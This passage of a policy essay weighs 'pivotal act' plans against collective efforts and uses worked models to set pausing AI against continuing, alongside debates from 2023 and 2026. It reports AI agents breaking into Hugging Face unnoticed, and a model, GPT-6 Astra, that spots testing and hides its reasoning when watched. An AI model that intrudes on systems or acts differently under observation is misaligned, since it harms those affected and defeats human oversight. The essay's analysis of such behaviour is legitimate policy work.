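| Humanity is more likely to survive | Perhaps decades later | None | Nothing anyone could observe in time |

The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed support to the early links. The Manhattan Project had no trouble recruiting leading scientists for a drastic purpose, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, although Germany never came close to having one, so even exaggerated fear of a rival's plan can cause a race. The United States had a monopoly for four years and didn't use it to stop the Soviet programme by force, which counts against the idea that such power always leads to rash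 use. But its proposal for international control of atomic energy failed. These events also involved governments, which have a legal authority that a private AI lab would lack.

One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* doubts that a plan for a pivotal act would make much difference to racing, because companies already have many other reasons to race. The record since then supports this. Critch wrote that none of the successful labs seemed to hold such a plan, yet by 2026 the top American companies were within about two months of one another, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked a clear lead. Knowledge of a hostile plan could still make the race worse. To show this, we would need a case in which rivals learned of such a plan at a known date and then changed their behaviour.

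A commenter on the sequel thinks the lab's intentions hardly matter, because a lab with a safe and highly capable AI would ask it what to do. The AI would then persuade the staff for or against a pivotal act, depending on whether it was a good idea. Rivals could foresee this, so they wouldn't care what the staff had planned. This objection doesn't cover hiring and partnerships, which come years before such an AI exists. It also assumes that rivals would trust the lab's AI, and they may have no reason to.

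Someone could also try to avoid the early harms by not founding such a project, and act only if the chance arises. Another commenter on the April post suggests a norm like this for well-meaning people who find they have an AI capable of a pivotal act. He argues that by then they'd know regulation had failed, since it hadn't stopped them. But if everyone knows about the norm, rivals have much the same reason to be afraid.

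### From early harms to survival

The near-term links in Critch's chain are the best supported, but they don't show which plan is better. A lab could lose its partners and still improve humanity's chance of survival. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this objection in a comment on the April post. He said Critch lists the problems with acting alone but never compares them with the difficulty of getting the world's governments to act together. Wentworth thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without counting the damage that planning it would do.

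A simple model shows where they differ. Let *q* be the chance that institutions prevent a catastrophe if no lab plans a pivotal act, and *q′* the lower chance if one does. Let *a* be the chance that the act succeeds. If institutions get their chance whenever the act doesn't succeed, planning the act is better when

a + (1 − a)q′ > q

Suppose institutions have a 30% chance of success and the plan cuts this to 20%. The act must then have more than a 12.5% chance of success to justify the plan. If institutions have only a 2% chance and the plan cuts it to 1%, just over 1% is enough. Two people can agree that the plan would cut the institutions' chances by at least a third and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The model also overstates the case for the act, because it leaves out the possibility that a failed attempt could itself cause a disaster.

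The value of *a* is as doubtful as that of *q*. One reader asked what the lab would do after disabling its rivals' hardware, since every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild what they had lost. To prevent that, the lab would have to hold off the world's armed forces or in effect become a world government. An AI that could do this safely might be no easier to build than one that is safe in every respect. Wentworth answered that an act wouldn't count as pivotal unless it prevented the rebuilding, and that such an act needn't always anger governments. But he said his own examples weren't meant to be realistic.

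In a comment on the sequel, Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's, estimated that if the future is saved, there is about a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process saves it. His main opponent in the discussion gave pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither estimate shows which plan to choose, because each depends on how often people would try the two plans. Suppose 980 out of 1,000 possible worlds rely on institutions, which succeed 10% of the time, and the other 20 rely on a pivotal act, which succeeds 20% of the time. Institutions save 98 worlds and acts save 4, so acts account for about 4% of the successes even though they are twice as likely to work.

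### Is the collective plan safer, or only vaguer?

Critch's example of a pivotal process is a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said a plan can sound less frightening just because its author has left it vague.

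The rest of the discussion supports his point. One engineer asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers or a spy agency, and whether it would act on another country's territory. Another commenter saw four possibilities. The system might shut down too much, or it might miss real cases. It might be precise but never change, so newer AI could get past it. Or its operators might keep updating it, which would give attackers a way in. A reader of the EA Forum copy of the April post said that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People can't compare a collective plan with a pivotal act until someone describes both in enough detail to forecast. Defenders of a pivotal act leave it just as vague, so these objections don't show that a collective plan is worse.

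Bensinger adds that a "safer" rule can mean one that makes a particular project less likely to cause a disaster, or one that makes a disaster less likely from any source. For example, when American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. He fears a similar result if extra steps slow down a careful AI developer while a careless one catches up. A careful lab that is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe would be a month too late if it also had to spend three months getting approval from a committee. But if its rival needed the same approval, the careful lab would keep its lead. Bensinger supports slowing the whole field now by means that don't make enemies.

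He also objects to treating pivotal acts as unmentionable. He argues that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that one will be necessary should want people to think it through in advance, because a rushed plan would be more dangerous. But Critch's mechanism applies here too. Another commenter warns that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, companies and governments will be less willing to trust them.

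Bensinger's main opponent expects safety to come from many small changes rather than one sharp turn. Bensinger replies that some things change gradually and others don't, so only an analysis of AI itself can show which to expect. The opponent suspects that this analysis starts from an intuition that intelligence comes in jumps. Both have a point, since a general tendency can't settle a particular case and an analysis of that case should make predictions people can check. Bensinger argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not an early form of general intelligence, which would involve new kinds of thinking. Since then, successive language models have progressed from GPT-3 to systems that speed up their makers' research. So far this fits the gradual view better, and gradual progress gives outsiders more warning, though a jump could still come.

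### Whether outsiders act when they see the danger

Wentworth's strongest evidence against Critch was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, despite frightening results and plenty of ideas for regulation. He thought AI should be harder to restrict because its dangers are less obvious and there is far more money in it. Another commenter replied that governments might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them than to a virus. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that events had been slight evidence against his view, since governments had moved marginally closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

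A better test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. The break-in was a striking demonstration of what AI could do, though Critch had imagined a lab choosing what to show and to whom.

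Politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September ten House members from both parties called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked for immediate legislation. After the November elections, a cross-party group of House members formed an AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

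The elections are weaker evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, which people oppose partly because they use electricity and water. The poll doesn't show how many voters had those worries and how many feared rogue agents.

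No binding federal rules had followed by early December. The House began its pre-election recess a day early, and President Trump called the fears a "hoax". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord, summarised in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, maintain internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the audits. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump described it as "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's reply that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

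Critch's mechanism works only if alarmed outsiders choose rules that reduce the danger he has in mind. Senator Josh Hawley wants to make companies liable for damage that their AI agents cause. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he rejected proposals to give the companies an antitrust exemption or a part in writing the rules, and said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Liability might make companies more careful about break-ins, but it adds little deterrence against a disaster that kills everyone, because no one could bring a lawsuit afterward.

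Existing institutions acted without waiting for Congress. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI under a Californian law on access to computers. California's 2025 law on safety frameworks predates the break-in, so it can't be a response to it. States may still act sooner than Congress, as Lau and colleagues note, and Democrats won full control of six more states in November. This is the piecemeal response that Critch hoped for, though investigations and lawsuits come only after something has gone wrong.

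By December the proposals had become stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The White House also told the leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. But the Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, expects the bills to have difficulty in Congress, since Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

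So Critch was right that a demonstration could alarm outsiders, but his critics can say that the alarm has not yet stopped anyone. The lack of a law after five months is only weak evidence for the critics, because few people would have expected one so soon. Suppose Critch's supporters had given a binding federal law a 30% chance by then, and his critics 5%. Someone who had given each view a 50% chance of being right should now give the supporters' view about 42%. A law in 2027 that bound every American developer would be much stronger evidence for Critch, while another year of serious incidents with no law would favour his critics. Neither outcome would show that governments can restrain developers in other countries, which his plan also needs.

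People at Yudkowsky's institute have moved toward a collective plan. Barnett and Scher recommend a worldwide halt, which is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to one lab acting alone, although they may prefer it because they have lost hope that any lab will build safe AI first. They still have to show that a halt would do more good than continuing AI development, and people have tried to answer that question with numbers.

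## Slowing AI development or continuing, argued with numbers

Slowing AI development could mean making companies wait two weeks before they use a new model in their own research, or stopping work on stronger models worldwide for decades. These strategies carry different risks, so anyone comparing a slowdown with continuing first needs to say what would stop, for how long, and who would have to agree.

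### The debate of 2023

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway.

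A simple pause could also backfire. Chips would keep improving while nobody trained larger models, creating a *compute overhang*, a store of unused computing power. When the pause ended, AI might advance in one large jump instead of many small steps, leaving researchers less chance to find problems in simpler systems first. A pause would hold back only the companies and countries that obeyed it, probably the ones that cared most about safety.

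Some debaters therefore preferred a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI became dangerous and end just before a rival caught up. Starting late would give researchers the most advanced models to study. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could spend almost all of that lead on safety. But this requires knowing when dangerous AI is close. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. With a range that wide, a two-year pause scheduled in advance would probably fall at the wrong time. Governments could instead wait until such AI exists, but Alexander sees a 25% chance that people would then have less than three years before they could no longer stop a hostile AI.

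David Manheim, another participant, suggested pausing only until governments had set up a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which Alexander thought might last a few decades at most. Training methods and chips improve, so eventually someone could train a dangerous system on a laptop.

Nora Belrose argued against any pause. She predicted that illegal labs would rent computers abroad, that the researchers least concerned about safety would work for countries outside the agreement, and that those countries would invest heavily to get ahead. She expected political pressure to end the pause abruptly as they caught up. She also thought that safety researchers needed advanced models to experiment on, and that theories written before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end, because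 governments had made some supposedly temporary moratoria permanent and regulators had almost stopped the building of nuclear power stations for decades.

A government could reasonably worry to some degree both that a pause would collapse early and that it would last for ever, even though only one of these could happen. Manheim wrote afterwards that Belrose had convinced him that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions, not values. Barnett also persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and another commenter, Gerald Monroe, persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought.

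### The calls to slow down in 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies in the summer of 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that it asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown now, so someone who thinks an immediate slowdown would be a mistake could still sign it.

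Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn what can go wrong by studying current models. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He considered the matter urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

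The case for slowing is strongest where ordinary competition leaves no time for necessary work. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that waits for better tests risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A rule that binds all companies would remove that risk, and would give legislators time to act and inspectors time to learn how to check that companies and countries comply.

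Amodei proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that governments finally try to include authoritarian states. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported him. The American and Chinese governments did not support him. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

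Alexander complains in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) that opponents keep attacking a pause by America alone, which almost nobody wants. He thinks better objections are that China might refuse an agreement or cheat on it, that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, and that gradual restrictions might become a permanent ban. He replies that China is behind and so has more to gain from a pause, that people could keep using existing chatbots, and that both countries could agree in advance on the conditions for resuming. China's hostile reaction to Amodei is some evidence against Alexander's optimism. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to chips, so China hasn't yet rejected a deal on equal terms.

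*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The break-even probability of a slowdown

Let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if development continues. If people attempt a slowdown, it holds with probability *h* and leaves a risk of *s*. Otherwise it fails and leaves a risk of *f*. The total risk from the attempt is *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*, and this is lower than *c* when

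h > (f − c) / (f − s)

The formula applies when *f* > *c* > *s*. All three must be causal forecasts for the same world, because governments may be more likely to slow down when AI is already more dangerous. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | *c* | *s* | *f* | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 12% | 28% | 50% |
| Failure does little harm | 20% | 12% | 22% | 20% |
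| Success does little good | 20% | 18% | 28% | 80% |

In the starting case, a slowdown with a 60% chance of holding leaves a total risk of 18.4%, which is lower than the risk from continuing. At 40% the risk is 21.6%, and continuing is better. If nobody can narrow *s* beyond 12–18% or *f* beyond 22–28%, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Someone who gives a slowdown a 90% chance of holding should still support it, and someone who gives it 10% should oppose it, but at 50% either option could carry the lower risk.

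Delay also has a cost, because people wait longer for AI's benefits. If that is as bad as adding 2 percentage points to the risk, the break-even probability in the starting case rises to

(28 − 20 + 2) / (28 − 12) = 62.5%

This assumes that a failed slowdown causes as much delay as a successful one. If only a successful one delays the benefits, the figure is about 57%.

If delay does no harm, people don't need to agree on how dangerous AI is to agree on whether to slow it down. If all three risks were a tenth as large, at 2%, 1.2% and 2.8%, the break-even probability would still be 50%. But if delay did as much harm as 2 percentage points of added risk, no slowdown would be worthwhile at these lower risks, since even one that was certain to succeed would remove only 0.8 points. People who think catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore reject a slowdown without believing that it would backfire.

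### Which disagreements change which numbers

| Disagreement | Number it changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous AI is at the present pace | *c* | Incidents, and expert estimates that differ widely |
| What safety researchers would do with more time | *s* | Better models to study, but less reliable tests |
| Whether a slowdown would ever end | *s* | Old moratoria that became permanent |
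| Whether rivals would overtake, or AI would jump afterwards | *f* | The size of America's lead, and simulations |
| Whether countries would make and keep an agreement | *h* | Past treaties and current politics |
| What people lose by waiting | Delay cost | Deaths that better medicine might prevent |

Amodei's rejection of a pause combines several of these disagreements. He calls a pause "infeasible", which means that *h* is low. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first is a reason to expect a high *f*. A pause would also delay the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build AI safely implies a lower *c*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. That question removes *h* and *f* from the argument. If Amodei still said no, better evidence about the danger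 might change his mind, but better treaties wouldn't.

#### How much extra time would help

To cut the risk from 20% to 12% in two years, safety researchers would have to remove about 22.5% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei's hopes for "an extra year or two" require something like that rate. If researchers removed only 5% a year, the risk would still be about 18% after two years, as in the case where success does little good, and it would take ten years to reach 12%.

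Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, expects slow progress. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

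Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Belrose argues that researchers need advanced models to study. They now have such models, so the argument gives some support to a slowdown, but it still counts against a long halt if the next generation will have faults that the current one doesn't show. The trouble with testing Astra suggests that researchers badly need more time, but also that they may find it hard to tell whether they have used it well.

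The restrictions that companies are considering would delay AI development by much less than two years. Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if companies kept it up throughout. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. If researchers remove 22.5% of the risk each year, four extra months would reduce a 20% risk to 18.4%, and four extra weeks would reduce it to 19.6%.

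Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even if dangerous models are six generations away, the waits would total only 84 days. He is right that this is very little time, but a short wait can still be worth trying if its failure would do hardly any harm. If success lowers the risk from 20% to 19.6% and failure raises it to 20.1%, the wait needs only a 20% chance of success to break even.

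#### Whether a slowdown would hold

In the 2023 debate, Monroe argued that countries wouldn't give up AI, since nuclear weapons had spread. Manheim replied that more countries would have nuclear weapons without treaties, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. But industry could replace the chemicals, and cloning people offers no obvious military advantage, so nuclear weapons are the closer comparison to AI. Barnett's moratoria also raise *h*, because restrictions on nuclear power lasted for decades, so some slowdowns evidently don't collapse, though Barnett worries that they become permanent.

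A longer slowdown gives researchers more time but also has more chances to collapse. Suppose researchers remove 5% of the risk each year, and a collapse at any point leaves a risk of 28%.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Two-year slowdown | Ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% chance of holding, total risk 19.0% | 60% chance of holding, total risk 18.4% |
| 10% | 81% chance of holding, total risk 19.9% | 35% chance of holding, total risk 22.4% |

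If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a ten-year slowdown is better than a two-year one. At 10%, the two-year slowdown is barely better than continuing, and the ten-year one is worse than continuing. Lifland's proposal therefore needs a much more durable agreement than Amodei's plan requires.

Inspections could make an agreement last longer. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander describes a plan in which chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and submit to inspections. Software on the chips would eventually let either America or China stop the chips from running. He compares these rules to the existing ones for Xanax, a common medication with some risk of addiction, and guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent. The plan would make cheating at large data centres harder, but it wouldn't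 stop training methods from becoming more efficient, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller collections of chips.

A worldwide slowdown is politically unlikely for now. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises, but neither government has promised to slow AI development. Public opinion is more favourable, since Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but that figure doesn't measure how many would accept a treaty with China.

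#### What failure would cost

Failure covers two different results. If governments negotiate but never sign, the risk may stay near *c*. If they sign and one of them secretly races ahead, the risk may be much higher. Suppose three in four failures are of the first kind, with a risk of 20%, and the rest are of the second, with a risk of 28%. The average risk after failure is then 22%, which gives a break-even probability of 20%. Critics who consider only the secret race will put the break-even probability at 50%.

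The damage from a broken agreement depends on how far ahead the careful side was before it slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that America led China by about four months in August 2026. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if it is measured by China's ability to advance the technology by itself. If Mowshowitz is right, America could slow down for longer before a secret Chinese project overtook it.

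If a company pauses training but continues its other research, the work stored up during the pause could cancel the delay. In Lifland's simulation, delaying the training of one large model by six weeks postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. This suggests that pausing training alone achieves little, but the simulation covers only one short delay. It can't show whether a sudden catch-up after several years would be more dangerous than steady progress.

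#### What waiting would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. At that rate, about 124 million people, or 1.5% of everyone alive, would die during a two-year delay. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, someone who gives every life equal weight should count the delay as a loss of 1.5 percentage points, close to the 2 points used above. A ten-year delay would mean a loss of about 7.5 points and raise the break-even probability in the starting case from 50% to 97%. New treatments would probably take much longer to reach patients, and existing AI could still produce some of them during a slowdown, so the true loss may be far smaller.

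### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The daily death toll comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which contains the most developed published argument against waiting long. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

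His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. With a risk *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33%.

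The 97% figure also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, the 1,400 years count as about 33, the 40 years count as 18, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 72%.

The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes the launch less dangerous each year. In a simple version of this model, the risk of the launch falls at a constant rate *k*, people die at a yearly rate *m₀* before the launch, and they die at the lower rate *m₁* after it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is higher than

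(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here *m₀* is 1/40 and *m₁* is 1/1,400. The middle column of the table gives the best delay for a starting risk of 20%. The last column gives the best delay at the same starting risk for someone who cares about all future generations and thinks other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year | Best delay, counting existing people | Best delay, counting all future generations |
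|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 46 years |
| 22.5% | 3.3 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

For existing people, the best delay is short both when safety research is slow and when it is very fast, because slow research adds little safety during the wait and very fast research soon makes the launch safe enough. Bostrom likewise finds that the best delay is a few years at most in most of his cases, and that long delays come from high starting risks and slow progress. For many cases, he advises moving quickly to the point where someone could build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. This resembles the surgical pause of 2023, and both depend on people recognising that point when they reach it.

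The table also shows why Lifland and Bostrom can agree that safety research is slow and still draw opposite conclusions. At 5% a year, existing people gain nothing by waiting, whereas future generations would want a delay of 46 years. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the paper leaves out important factors in choosing the best overall timeline, including an analysis that counts future generations. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best from that point of view. Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls the new paper "highly disappointing".

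Other critics object that the view the paper models in full leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. A defender could answer that governments rarely give much weight to people who won't be born for centuries. But many people alive today also want their children and their society to survive, and a model of individual life expectancy doesn't count that wish.

Critics also point out that medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. If it gave people 100 remaining years instead of 40, the best delays in the first two rows would become about 5 and 7 years, so waiting would be better even where launching at once had been best.

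The last column is just as sensitive to its assumptions. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. If all of that counted as a permanent loss, the yearly risk of waiting would be about 0.7% instead of 0.1%, and the best delays would fall from 46 and 15 years to about 10 and 8. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has to weigh the danger of AI against the dangers of a world without it. Alexander still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a great deal.

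Bostrom's basic model does not include *h* or *f*. In it, somebody can choose the launch date, which no company or government can do alone. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, but the delays he finds best assume that everyone keeps to them.

### How omissions could reverse the verdict

The break-even formula has the opposite weakness. It allows for failure but treats every slowdown that holds as equally successful. Barnett's permanent pause is one exception. Suppose one in ten slowdowns that hold never ends, and a world that never builds advanced AI faces Alexander's 50% chance of disaster. In the starting case, this raises *s* from 12% to 15.8% and the break-even probability from 50% to 66%, so a slowdown with a 60% chance of holding would no longer be worth attempting.

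Counting partial success would shift the result in the other direction, making long slowdowns look better. The earlier calculation treated a ten-year agreement that collapses in its ninth year as no better than one that collapses after a month, even though the longer one gives researchers at least eight years to work.

The numbers may also depend on one another. Countries that cooperate well enough to keep an agreement would probably also use the time well. Suppose half of possible worlds are cooperative, and in those a slowdown has a 90% chance of holding and leaves a risk of 4% if it does. In the other half, a slowdown has a 10% chance of holding and leaves a risk of 20% if it does. *c* and *f* are the same as in the starting case. On average, *h* is 50% and *s* is 12%, and with those values the formula gives an exact tie between slowing and continuing. But attempting a slowdown would lower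 the risk by 13.6 points in the cooperative worlds and raise it by 7.2 points in the others, an average reduction of 3.2 points. If the two chances of holding were swapped, so that slowdowns held mostly where they did little good, *h* and *s* would have the same averages, but an attempt would raise the average risk by 3.2 points.

Campaigning for a slowdown also has effects if no slowdown happens. Alexander supports working for a global pause but opposes the demand that companies, countries and employees stop on their own. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, his reason is that a global pause will probably not happen, and the world will then depend on having people who care about safety inside the companies. If those people have quit, both *c* and *f* will be higher. Suppose a campaign increases the risk without a pause from 20% to 21%, and a pause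 would reduce the risk to 12%. If the chance of a pause was 10%, the campaign has to double it to 20% to keep the total risk unchanged. Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks people who resign from the big labs and raise the alarm are obviously having an effect. They disagree about how much a campaign changes the chance of a pause and the risk without one, and nobody has measured either change.

The three risks also don't distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. If a failed slowdown led to a lasting dictatorship under whichever country overtook the others, and continuing led to extinction, someone who thought one much worse than the other could reach a different conclusion from the same probabilities. The numbers also leave out outcomes that nobody has thought of.

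The formula also assumes that governments choose once and for all. They could instead build the means to inspect chips and admit evaluators now, and wait until they know more to decide whether to slow down. The 1,224 employees asked for roughly this, and it could be worth doing even for someone who thinks a slowdown today would fail.

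## Ways to choose when the forecasts are weak

One way to act without a confident forecast is to prepare to slow AI down but put off deciding whether to do it. Planners and philosophers have proposed several others. RAND, an American policy research institute, titled its summary of one method *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013). These methods can let people choose without agreeing on how likely each future is, but most still depend on another kind of prediction that is easy to overlook.

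### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, planners look for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes designed the method for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the results.

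Planners begin by writing down what they could do, what they can't control, how they will judge the results, and how these affect one another. A computer simulation then works out how each strategy would do in hundreds to millions of futures. The planners pick a promising strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which that strategy has high regret, meaning that some other strategy would have done much better. The planners use those failures to design a new strategy and search again.

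Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this by asking how hard the world should push to cut pollution per unit of economic output during the twenty-first century. Among the fixed plans they tested first, modest ones failed in futures that needed drastic action, and ambitious ones wasted money in futures where the environment was in no danger. One modest plan did well in three scenarios that another research group had popularized, but it failed badly when Lempert's team slightly changed the assumptions of one scenario.

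They next tried a target that pollution per unit of output should not rise after 2010. It looked robust until a computer search found a future in which cleaning up cost poor countries about ten times as much as in the past, and their economies collapsed while governments kept to the target. So the team added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target if it cost more than 1% of economic output. This did much better in futures with fast growth and slow technical progress. The computer still found futures in which it failed, and the team described these so that anyone who adopted the plan would know the risks.

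Although the method avoids a single best guess about the future, planners still need a simulation to predict what each strategy would lead to in each future, and they must decide which futures are plausible. In the search for the target's worst case, Lempert and colleagues discarded 837 of 1,502 simulated futures because the population figures for 2050 seemed unrealistic. They advise planners to consider too many futures rather than too few, since including an impossible future harms the analysis less than leaving out one that matters.

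*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions. Climate planners can at least use well-tested physics to link emissions to warming, but nobody has a comparable model of how rival governments would respond to an AI slowdown. A simulation of their responses would therefore mostly reproduce its programmers' opinions.

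### A regret table for a slowdown

People can use the same idea without a computer if they consider only a few futures. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and if it is hard, rival countries either cooperate with a slowdown or defect from it. The table gives invented chances of a good outcome for three strategies, with the regret in brackets. The conditional plan slows development only if inspectors can verify that rivals are slowing down too.

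| | Easy | Hard, rivals cooperate | Hard, rivals defect | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 90% (0) | 40% (30) | 40% (0) | 30 |
| Slow down | 85% (5) | 70% (0) | 30% (10) | 10 |
| Slow down if verified | 88% (2) | 62% (8) | 38% (2) | 8 |

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which does not require estimating how likely each future is. Here that is the conditional plan, which is never the best of the three but is at most 8 points behind the best.

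But every regret in the table is a comparative forecast of how much worse one strategy would do than another in the same future, and the ranking depends on these forecasts. If setting up inspections takes longer than expected, the conditional plan's 62% might fall to 55%. Its largest regret would then be 15, and slowing down without conditions would rank first. The ranking changes once the conditional plan's chance drops below 60%, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within two points.

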